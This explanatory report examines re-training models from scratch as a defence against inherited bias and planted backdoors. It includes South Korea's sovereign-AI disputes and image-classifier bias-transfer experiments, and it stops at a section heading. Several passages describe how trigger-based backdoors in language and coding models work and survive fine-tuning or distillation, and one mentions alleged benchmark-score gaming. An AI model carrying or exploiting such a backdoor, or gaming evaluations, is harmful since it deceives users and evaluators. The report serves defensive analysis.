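# Re-training a model from scratch as a defence against inherited bias and hidden behaviour

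## What comes with pre-trained weights, and what training from scratch replaces

Re-training from scratch is a proposed defence for developers who have built an AI system on weights that someone else trained and who no longer trust those weights. The developer discards them, gives a model of the same kind random weights, and trains it again. This removes any accidental bias or deliberately planted behaviour that the old weights carried. But a developer can pay for a very expensive training run and still reintroduce the same fault through the data or the code. Specialists disagree about how often that happens and whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

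### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Its output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes as the parameters that encode what a trained model has learned. Nobody can tell what rules a model follows by reading these numbers.

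Training is the process that sets those numbers. A program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. In its simplest form one step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, g(t) is the gradient (how fast the error grows as each weight grows) and η is a small step size. Adding up T steps gives

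w(finished) = w(start) − η · [g(0) + g(1) + … + g(T−1)]

Real training programs use more elaborate update rules, but the finished weights are always the starting weights plus corrections, which depend on the examples in the new run. Behaviour that those examples put no pressure on may survive almost unchanged, which is the technical reason to worry about inheritance.

In pre-training, w(start) is random and the examples are an enormous body of text. This produces pre-trained weights, which the maker may keep private or publish as "open weights". Fine-tuning starts from those weights and usually needs far less data. A hospital might fine-tune a public model on a few thousand discharge letters so that it writes summaries in the house style. Many developers use a lighter method and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. Continued pre-training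 also starts from pre-trained weights but trains the model on a large new corpus, for instance to teach it a language that it handles badly.

### Why most developers start from someone else's weights

Organisations use pre-trained weights mostly because pre-training a capable model takes more computing power, data and skill than most of them have, while finished weights are often free to download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. It concluded that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. The committees wanted to discourage the practice, so their account of its appeal is easier to believe.

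Developers' habits and tools also favour starting from pre-trained weights. *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, describes developers' interest shifting from training whole models to adapting finished ones as the earlier stages grow more complex and opaque. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public platform for sharing models, reports that Thinking Machines Lab built all the model options in Tinker, its fine-tuning service, on open weights. It also reports that over 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on its platform, though an account is weak evidence that a company has put anything into production.

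Publishers of open weights also tend to withhold the data and code that another developer would need to repeat the training run. Interconnects compares open weights to a single version of a program, and a full recipe of data and code to something any company can modify and run again. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. So a developer who discards open weights can seldom re-run the original training without a suspect document, because the list of documents is private.

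Estimates of how widespread this reliance is vary by source. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reported on 1 December that Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, over 170,000 of them derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. That fits the platform's summer count, which Constellation Research quotes as 151,448 Qwen derivatives, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba's figure in August was more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), probably because the two counts use different rules about what to include. None of these totals measures use, and 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of the summer report, states that 85.6% of models on the platform have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime.

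At least one vendor has said that 70% of new fine-tunes start from a Chinese base model. The figure comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) and is accurate for public uploads in one month, February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 prominent open language models and count newer models on Hugging Face whose uploaders name one of the 1,500 as parent. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only repackaged to run on a personal computer. China's share of the new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, when Qwen alone had 69%. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at 40% or more over the period from May 2025 to March 2026. The data don't include fine-tunes that companies keep to themselves.

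A count from South Korea gives a lower figure but supports the same conclusion. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% were derived from Chinese models, compared with 1.2% of new releases in 2023. The count is by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea, as reported by Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. 华尔街见闻 reports that most US open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were also fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones.

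### What a product's label leaves out

A model derived from another can have derivatives of its own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and finds 146, many from independent developers. Anyone along such a chain can rename the model, so a buyer who sees only the last name may not know whose weights it contains. The usual ways of tracking software dependencies are little help because, as the network-equipment company Cisco points out, a model's dependencies are in its learned weights, and no manifest file lists them.

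*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cisco and the model-fingerprinting firm VAIL, tested how much of that ancestry stays detectable. The researchers chose the Nemotron family from the American chipmaker NVIDIA, because NVIDIA documents where each model began. Of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, 27 started from Qwen weights, ten from NVIDIA's own and nine from Llama, Meta's family. Only one of the 27 Qwen descendants has "Qwen" in its name, whereas all nine Llama descendants have "Llama" in theirs. A model's ancestry can also involve several companies. NVIDIA trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen weights on the answers of a larger DeepSeek model.

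The study used Cisco's tool, which compares models' weights directly, and VAIL's, which compares their responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed its nearest neighbours in a catalogue (15 out of 184 models for Cisco, 100 out of 1,159 for VAIL) and counted how many were Qwen models. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the Qwen-derived Nemotrons' neighbours by Cisco's method and 28.1% by VAIL's. They make up 12.0% and 14.9% of the two catalogues, so they appeared 1.74 and 1.89 times as often as expected by chance. Among the Llama-derived Nemotrons' neighbours, Qwen's share was 0.0% by Cisco's method and 3.9% by VAIL's.

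These are averages over catalogues that the two firms assembled themselves, and they confirm an ancestry that NVIDIA had already published. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate, and hold that only documents, a check of the weights or an authoritative outside analysis can establish descent. Establishing descent does not show that the model inherited any particular flaw. Still, a developer who wants to know whether re-training is relevant must first find out what the model started from, and the model's name is poor evidence of that.

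### Inherited bias and backdoors

Two quite different things might come with the weights. An inherited bias is a systematic tendency that the finished model owes to its starting weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model to draft references for job applicants, and the drafts praise men for brilliance and women for warmth when the files are identical except for the name. Probably nobody intended it. And anyone can measure it: run a thousand files through the model twice, change only the name, and compare the wording. (Whether the tendency came from the weights or from the company's own sample letters takes a further test.)

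A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose and that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. Suppose a coding model writes sound code in every test but weakens the password check when a request mentions one project name. A tester who does not know the name and never types it will see no fault. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. If 970 out of 1,000 requests with the project name produce the weak check, the rate is 97%.

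A team can measure a bias before and after a repair to see whether the repair worked, but it should expect a clean test result whether or not a model has a backdoor. Discarding the weights therefore has more appeal against planted behaviour than against ordinary bias. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning, and others in which they passed from one model to another through distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Researchers built those backdoors deliberately, and built some specifically to last, so the experiments show that backdoors can survive but not how often they do so outside experiments.

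### What goes into a training run

Starting weights are the first input to a run, and the most visible. The others are these:

- **Data:** the text or other examples on which the developer trains the model.
- **Outputs of other models:** answers, labels or scores that an older model generated and that the new one learns from.
- **Model design:** the number and arrangement of layers, and also the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Developers often borrow an existing tokenizer even for a model that is otherwise new.
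- **Code:** the programs that filter the data, run the training and save the result.
- **Random numbers:** the draws that set the starting values and the order of the examples. A single number, the seed, fixes them.

Other models' outputs may influence a model even if it has none of their weights. Ten models in the Nemotron study have NVIDIA's own weights and no documented Qwen weights. Cisco's catalogue includes nine of them, and by its weight-based method they are on average no closer to Qwen than chance (Qwen models make up 11.9% of their neighbours and 12.0% of the catalogue). By VAIL's behaviour-based method, the ten are closer than chance on average (20.4% against 14.9%). NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, and Chang and colleagues offer influence through data or teacher models as one possible explanation. This is only a hint, because ten models are few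 and the two catalogues differ.

The initial random values also belong on the list, because they leave traces in the weights that training does not erase, whatever their effect on behaviour. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a forensic report of November 2026, recovered such traces from the published weights of finished models and used them to work out which chips had generated the values.

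The table sets these inputs against four kinds of training. "Choice" means that the developer may change the input or carry it over.

| Input | Fine-tuning | Continued pre-training | Distillation | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Kept | Kept | Choice | **Replaced** |
| Data | Some added | Much added | Choice | Choice |
| Outputs of other models | Choice | Choice | Teacher's outputs added | Choice |
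| Model design | Usually kept | Usually kept | Choice | Choice |
| Code | Choice | Choice | Choice | Choice |
| Random numbers | Choice, for the new stage | Choice, for the new stage | Choice | Choice |

The only change that training from scratch requires is starting from weights that hold nothing learned. A careful developer would also clean the data, rewrite the code and pick a new seed, but each of those is a separate decision that takes extra work, and a run that skips them all still counts as training from scratch. The starting values can even match those of an earlier run, because the same script with the same seed on the same hardware will normally draw the same ones.

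In distillation, a student model that starts from random weights meets the definition of training from scratch, but it may learn nearly everything it knows from another model's answers. For that reason, Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as a line of descent, just as they count copied weights. They do not count training on synthetic data alone, although the two can look much alike in practice. A requirement like South Korea's rule on newly initialised weights covers only the starting weights, so a model can satisfy it and still inherit a teacher model's behaviour.

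## Three views: start again, repair the weights, or check everything else

The value of a rule about starting weights depends on what one expects to go wrong with a borrowed model. Some people would start again, because discarding suspect weights also discards every fault in them, including those nobody has found. Others would repair the weights, since they think a developer can correct most faults for a small fraction of what a new run costs. Others would check everything else, because they think a new run only moves the developer's trust from the old weights to the data, code and people behind the new ones. South Korea made starting again national policy, and people argued for all three positions in the dispute that followed in January 2026.

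### The case for starting again

To repair a model's weights, a developer has to know what to fix. Someone who has measured a bias knows this, but someone who only suspects a backdoor doesn't, because a clean test result can't rule one out. Training from scratch avoids this problem by replacing the old weights with fresh random values, so nothing stored in them can reach the new model directly, however well someone hid it. The developer doesn't have to find the fault, understand how it works, or trust the company that made the weights.

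Many who publicly argue for training from scratch have a different worry, which is dependence on other companies' models. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that open-weight licences are becoming more restrictive and a company that publishes its weights today may stop tomorrow. They conclude that only pre-training one's own model, and running it on one's own processors, fully removes the risk. They also think this costs less than most people assume, and put the computing cost of Motif 3, a strong Korean model trained from scratch, at about $15 million including experiments. Some companies, including the American start-up Arcee, have made the same choice.

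Dependence and hidden faults are separate problems with the same remedy. A safe licence does not rule out a backdoor, and a model's maker may be able to change its licence next year even if the weights have no faults. The South Korean government's stated reasons for banning inherited weights concerned dependence, so its case shows how such a ban works in practice but not how often inherited weights are faulty.

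### South Korea's rule

The government wanted a national supply of AI in case American or Chinese companies suddenly raised their fees or withdrew their licences, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. So when it launched the project in June 2025, it asked for a domestic model that was designed and pre-trained from scratch and had no licensing problems with other companies' models. It ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

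Fifteen consortia applied, and five won places in August 2025: Naver Cloud (part of the country's leading search company), LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. The government supplied data and helped with processors, and planned to drop the weakest teams about every six months until two remained.

Everyone understood that a team could not fine-tune a foreign language model and enter the result, but it was much less clear whether a team could attach a foreign part to its own language model. The disputed part was the vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into numbers for the language model to process. In early January 2026, days before the first evaluation, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily (*Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*) that the ministry had still set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global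 standard existed.

### Two accusations within a week

On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its entry, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, small sets of numbers that rescale the signals inside a network. Upstage responded the next day by showing its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) at a public session in Seoul. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that these established that training had started from random values. Ko apologised for raising the suspicion without verifying it and accepted that LayerNorm similarity alone could not support the conclusion.

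Part of the complaint still stood. According to The Asia Business Daily, Ko also said that the two models had almost identical structures and that Upstage had apparently reused most of GLM's training code without disclosing it. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, told Digital Today that the company had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to make the model easier for developers to run, that the licence allowed this, and that Upstage had since corrected the attribution. His explanation covers the code for running the model, not the code for training it.

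Developers then compared the vision encoder in Naver's entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B, with the one in Alibaba's Qwen models and found a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%. Naver confirmed that it had used Qwen's encoder.

### What a similarity of 99.51% means

Cosine similarity treats two sets of weights as two long lists of numbers, a and b, and measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

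cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| · |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the first list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and |b| is the length of the second. The result is 1, or 100%, if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if the two are at right angles. For example, the list (2, −1, 3) scores 99.9% with (2.1, −0.9, 2.9) and 7% with (−1, 3, 2).

A high score can happen by chance when the lists being compared have three numbers, but not when they have millions. Two independent random lists of n numbers, centred on zero, typically score within about 1/√n of zero, which is 0.1% for a million weights. Training doesn't normally make unrelated weights similar either, because very many arrangements of weights do the same job and each run ends at a different one. A score of 99.51% across a whole encoder therefore means, for practical purposes, that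 one set of weights came from the other or that both came from a common ancestor.

The score also suggests how much Naver changed the weights afterwards. An untouched copy would score 100%. If further training moves a list at right angles to its original direction, by a fraction r of its original length, the score becomes 1/√(1 + r²), and 99.51% corresponds to an r of about 0.10. So Naver's encoder looks like Qwen's after a modest amount of extra training. This assumes the developers compared it with the exact release Naver had used, which is uncertain because several press accounts name "Qwen 2.4", while Naver's technical report names Qwen2.5-VL.

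Nearly the same test misled Ko because LayerNorm scale factors usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. Two unrelated lists whose entries average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18 have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 0.18²), or about 97%, which is almost exactly what Ko found. The Pearson correlation guards against this by subtracting each list's average before making the same calculation. The two unrelated lists would then score about zero, but Naver's encoder still scored 98.98%.

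The test does not show how a model behaves. If someone shuffles the units inside one layer of a network and moves their connections to match, the outputs stay exactly the same but the similarity collapses. More worryingly, if somebody had planted a backdoor in one copy of Qwen's encoder with a little extra training, the clean and tampered copies could easily both score around 99% against Naver's. The figure is good evidence that Naver's encoder could have inherited a fault from Qwen's, but other tests are needed to find out whether there was a fault to inherit. Lim Seong-bin, a statistics professor at Korea University whom Lee quotes, warned that cosine similarity alone cannot establish even the narrower charge of plagiarism.

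### The ministry's decision and Naver's reply

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the first results on 15 January 2026. It dropped two teams instead of the one it had planned to drop. NC AI failed on benchmark performance. Naver passed that part, as Digital Today reports, but the ministry disqualified it for lack of originality.

Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, explained the decision at a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). The core requirement was that a team initialise the weights and then form them through its own training. Ryu did not object to open-source software, or to outside encoders as such, but a team could not qualify by "free-riding on someone else's training experience". According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, he said that a team using an existing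 open model should have reset its weights completely and rebuilt them with data it secured independently. The ministry also wanted teams to have control free of outside licensing constraints and to credit open-source work properly. It found that Upstage and SK Telecom had not credited sources adequately, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect whether they passed.

Ryu described the offence in two ways, though, and they don't quite agree. In one answer, the problem was that Naver had used the encoder weights "frozen", meaning that training left them unchanged. In another, it was that Naver had not reset them. Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), describes the vision encoder as unfrozen throughout training so that it could learn Korean landmarks, cultural subjects and dense Korean script. A similarity of 99.51% rather than 100% fits that account,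 so "frozen" is apparently wrong for the vision encoder that started the row. The term does apply to the audio encoder in a smaller sister model. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes that encoder as pre-trained and frozen, and says it had itself started from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model.

The distinction matters for inherited faults. If the problem was that the encoder was frozen, some extra training would have fixed it, but the finished encoder would still have been Qwen's weights plus corrections. The benefits that advocates of starting again promise require a full reset.

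Naver argued that the encoder was replaceable and beside the point. It compared the language model, which it had built entirely in-house, to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve. It said it had its own vision technology, had chosen a proven standard module for stability and compatibility, and could switch to its own encoder later. Critics answered that an encoder does more than a nerve, because it also determines which parts of an image count. Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters. The ministry declined to consider a further explanation that Naver sent after the evaluation had begun. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Ryu added that, as far as the ministry knew, Naver had never asked beforehand whether outside encoders were acceptable. Naver accepted the decision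 and did not reapply.

Whether this was fair is disputed. Kan and colleagues think the government did not settle how the rule applied to auxiliary parts until after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry replies that the guidelines contained relevant wording and examples and that it had explained the idea at information sessions. That is hard to accept in full, because a ministry official admitted in early January that no specific criteria existed. But the government did ask for a model pre-trained from scratch in its call for proposals, and Choi Byungho, who directs Korea University's AI research institute, thought Naver's entry was unlikely to qualify on a strict reading.

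Five months later Naver did replace the encoder. Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) describes HyperCLOVA X CLIP, a vision encoder with about 637 million parameters that the company trained from random values in a run that processed about 30 billion image-text samples. Naver used it in a model one-eighth the size of the disqualified one. The new model beat the 8B Omni on every benchmark that Naver compared, but Naver had also changed the later stages of training, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new encoder. Naver had also changed its argument, and now told defence customers that they could adopt a model with confidence only if its maker had built it on its own technology, which is roughly what the ministry had said in January.

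### Later rounds

The ministry promised clearer rules for the second round, including scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself. Digital Today reported that the teams began work before the ministry had published any details. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, another large internet company, all declined to compete for the vacant place, which went to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff.

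On 18 August, after Motif's first round, the ministry dropped it and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, although Motif 3 was the highest-scoring model from any country except the United States and China. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) quotes Ryu's explanation that Motif had done less well on usability and applicability. Motif objected, and *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmarks, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry then published the total scores, which *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives as 70.6 points for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif.

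Independence was still a condition of entry. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that the panel's ten outside experts checked every model against a minimum standard of independence as well as scoring it. But the ministry's reasons for dropping Motif were unrelated to where its weights came from.

The project then began to look less secure. In late September the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation at all, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). In October the government announced a separate effort to build a model that could compete with the leading Chinese open ones, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the existing project would continue but turn towards particular industries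 and practical uses. Three teams remain in the third round. The ministry expects to choose two of them in February 2027, a month before the larger programme begins, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

### The case for repair

Naver's position in January was close to the case for repairing the weights. The company had taken a part that already worked, trained it further for Korean use, and saw no sense in making it again. People who favour repair apply the same reasoning to a model with faults, and would correct the faults while keeping the rest.

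The company whose model praises male applicants for brilliance and female ones for warmth could fine-tune the model on a few thousand balanced letters, then run the same paired files through it to see whether the gap has closed. Retraining from scratch would discard the gap along with everything the model has learned about grammar, job titles and the form of a reference, and the company would have to pay to teach it all of that again. The first of four pre-training stages for HyperCLOVA X 32B Think used 6 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 600 million tokens, a generous amount, would need roughly one ten-thousandth of that stage's computation, since each token takes about the same amount.

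Another argument against retraining, which its advocates tend to overlook, is that thousands of developers have used the popular open weights and have had time to run into their oddities. A new model will have faults of its own, and because nobody has used it yet, its owner will have to discover them one at a time.

Repair requires the right to alter the weights, which Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, made central to the Korean argument. Lee told Digital Today that the country should reconsider its insistence on training from scratch, because the ability to modify and operate a model independently is what matters. That seems correct for licences and for any fault that someone can measure, but it is less reassuring for a backdoor. The company with the biased references can measure whether the gap is closing, but a company that tries to fine-tune away a suspected backdoor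 without knowing the trigger has no similar way to track its progress.

### The case for checking everything else

According to its technical report, Naver would still have relied on other models even if it had trained its vision encoder from scratch. It selected Korean training documents with a quality scorer that it had fine-tuned from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, another Alibaba model. It also adapted an open-source tokenizer of the kind OpenAI publishes, and used language models to rewrite documents and write out reasoning steps for mathematics problems.

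None of this amounts to copying weights into the finished model, and there is no evidence that any of it did harm. But if a scorer rates some kind of document too low, the training data will exclude that kind, and the model will lack whatever those documents would have taught it, even if its starting weights were random. The people who would check everything else see a new run as changing whom the developer trusts. Instead of trusting whoever made the old weights, the developer now trusts whoever wrote the web pages, filters, synthetic text and training scripts, and there may be many more of them. Someone can even build a backdoor into a model's design, where it will remain after the model is retrained from scratch.

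The Upstage affair partly supports them, because the dispute began with similarity scores but was settled by logs and checkpoints that documented the training run. The ministry's first-round experts also read training logs, so South Korea's policy was never purely a rule about weights.

Records can be missing, however, and inspecting the finished model is a poor substitute. Before the second-round results, an American data company, AfterQuery, reportedly offered the Korean teams data and methods for raising particular benchmark scores. The ministry said that Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index, had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or over-fitting. Industry figures replied that the firm sees only a model's answers, and that it is hard to tell from these what data the model learned from (서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*). Anyone trying to verify a clean re-training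 from outside faces the same difficulty.

Checking also needs enough competent people that the same ones don't do all of it. A parliamentary audit in October revealed that five of the eight evaluators who chose the replacement team had sat on earlier panels for the project, three of them on the panel for the round that eliminated Naver (최, 2026, *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*). This doesn't prove bad judgement, but it suggests that a country may have few people qualified for the job.

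### The questions that divide them

A developer could combine all three approaches, and a rich one might. With a limited budget the choice turns on four questions of fact:

- Where does the fault lie? If the biased references came from the company's own sample letters, a new run on those letters will bring the bias back, and the company will have discarded good weights for nothing. Starting again makes sense only if the old weights are at least partly to blame.
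- What does a new run cost? Fifteen million dollars is a small sum for a government and an impossible one for most hospitals. It covers only the computing, experiments included. Data and skilled staff cost extra, and the new model may turn out weaker than the old one.
- How reliable is repair? It is not enough that a repair removes the faults its designers tested for. The case for starting again rests on faults that nobody knows about, so the useful evidence comes from experiments in which one team plants a fault and another tries to remove it without knowing the trigger.
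- What else carries faults? If data, other models' outputs, design and code seldom do, then fresh weights come close to a fresh start. If they often do, the developer has to check them too.

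## Whether weights pass on bias, and whether a fresh start removes it

The best evidence that a model can inherit biases from its starting weights comes from image classifiers, which need little enough compute to be trained twice on the same pictures, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, after a series of tests in which they planted the bias themselves. They found that biases pass through the weights and that training from random weights avoids them. Later studies suggest that enough new data can overwrite an inherited bias without a fresh start, and that a fresh start often reduces accuracy.

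### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias alone

Salman and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, the simplest kind. It multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability with a function σ, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient for one example is

(σ(w · x) − y) · x

where y is the right answer, 1 or 0. The part in brackets is a single number, the error, so every correction to the weights is a multiple of the example itself. All the corrections together are a combination of the new examples, and mathematicians call the set of possible combinations the span of those examples. Fine-tuning cannot move the weights in any direction outside it. If the classifier relies on something that never appears in the new data, it will rely on it just as much afterwards.

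For example, suppose a classifier uses two features to decide whether a picture shows a dog. The first is 1 for floppy ears and −1 for pointed ones. The second is 1 if the picture has a yellow square in the corner and 0 if it doesn't. In the previous owner's data, the squares were mostly in pictures of dogs, so the weights start at (0.2, 3). The new owner's pictures have no squares, and in them 82% of the floppy-eared animals and 18% of the pointed-eared ones are dogs.

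For one floppy-eared dog, x = (1, 0) and y = 1. The classifier gives σ(0.2) = 0.55, so the error is −0.45 and the gradient is (−0.45, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the weights move from (0.2, 3) to (0.245, 3). Further training raises the first weight to 1.52, which fits the data best, but the second stays at exactly 3 because every other picture also has a zero in second place. The finished classifier correctly gives a pointed-eared animal an 18% chance of being a dog, but adding a yellow square raises that to 81%.

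The table compares this with a classifier that starts from small random weights, (0.01, −0.02). The table also includes results for two other sets of target data (the new owner's examples), both of which also contain pictures that show a square but no ears.

| Target data | Weights after fine-tuning | Weights after training from scratch | Chance of "dog" for pointed ears plus a square |
|---|---|---|---|
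| No squares | (1.52, 3) | (1.52, −0.02) | 81% fine-tuned, 18% from scratch |
| Squares, half of them on dogs | (1.52, 0) | (1.52, 0) | 18% for both |
| Squares, 95% of them on dogs | (1.52, 2.94) | (1.52, 2.94) | 81% for both |

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved the general rule for classifiers of this kind. The finished weights are the sum of a part that depends only on the new data and the part of the starting weights at right angles to those data. The starting weights therefore matter only for inputs that differ from the new examples in a way that those examples never differed from each other. This applies to useful knowledge as well as to bias. If yellow squares really had been a sign of dogs, the classifier trained from scratch would have been worse.

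Deep networks are more complicated because their layers act on each other's outputs, so a correction prompted by ears can also change the response to squares. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With the settings Salman and colleagues used in their dog-and-cat test (below), though, it would shrink a weight that training didn't otherwise change by less than 0.1%. Experiments are needed to find out how much bias survives in a real network.

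### A yellow square in ImageNet

Many image models start from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes, left the labels correct, and trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network. They then adapted the network to other datasets whose training pictures had no squares.

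Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that the network gets wrong once the square is added. A square can cause some mistakes in any network, so they ran the same test on one trained on clean ImageNet. When they retrained only the last layer, the network with the planted bias was more sensitive to the square than the clean one on every target dataset they plotted. That is unsurprising, because retraining the last layer of a ResNet-18 for a ten-class task changes only about 5,000 of some 11 million weights. Fine-tuning all the layers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

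Marking more of the dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to the square, but had no clear effect on how much of that sensitivity carried over to the fine-tuned network. Even a small share of marked pictures was enough for the bias to carry over. So a developer who measures a bias in pretrained weights can't assume that a weak bias will fade in fine-tuning or that a strong one will persist.

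The researchers also tried adding squares at random to every class of the target data, as in the second row of the table. This removed the bias when they fine-tuned the whole network, but did not remove all of it when they retrained only the last layer. In an appendix, they repeated the basic test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, with several other network designs. Under full fine-tuning, the square affected all of them less than it affected ResNet-18, so the main results on full fine-tuning come from the most susceptible design they tried.

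### People with dogs, and age with gender

Salman and colleagues also tested a more natural bias than a yellow square. From COCO, a collection of pictures of everyday scenes, they chose those in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. A network trained on these pictures leaned towards "dog" when a person was present. They then fine-tuned it on 485 dogs and 485 cats with no people in sight, and it remained highly sensitive to people, whether they retrained only the last layer or all of them. A comparison network that had never seen people also reacted to them slightly, probably because of other objects in the same pictures, so the inherited bias is the difference between the two networks' sensitivity to people.

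In the other test, the network had to classify faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, as old or young. In the biased starting data, 4,000 of the 5,000 young faces were women and 4,000 of the 5,000 old ones were men. The researchers then fine-tuned on 10,000 different faces, half old and half young, in three versions: all women, 80% women, and half women. In every version, the network with the biased start was more sensitive to gender than one whose starting data had been balanced, even after full fine-tuning.

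The equal split is the most worrying of the three because the span argument can't explain it. Those faces included old and young people of both sexes in equal numbers, so the new data did work against the bias, and a linear classifier would eventually have lost it. Real networks can evidently keep a bias for longer than the simple theory predicts.

### Tennis balls and chain-link fences

Salman and colleagues had planted or exaggerated the bias in all of these tests, but their last experiment used biases that ImageNet already had. A network trained on ImageNet tends to label a picture "tennis ball" when it contains a round yellow shape and "chain-link fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of animals and vehicles, in ten classes that include neither balls nor fences. The researchers drew the two patterns over its test pictures, then compared networks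 fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

The ten classes are equally common, so a network that ignores the patterns should give each label about 10% of the time. The networks trained from scratch came close to that, but the fine-tuned ones gave heavily skewed answers, even with full fine-tuning. The same happened when the researchers drew fences over pictures of birds, flowers, food and scenery, or yellow balls over pictures of aircraft.

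This is the closest thing to a direct test of the defence, because both kinds of network learned the task from the same pictures but started from different weights, and the fresh start worked. However, people will rarely submit a picture of a frog with a tennis ball drawn over it, so the test measures sensitivity to a pattern but doesn't show how often that sensitivity would cause mistakes in use. This limitation matters less for a backdoor stored in the weights, because an attacker can supply the unusual input on purpose.

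### When new data overwrite the old bias

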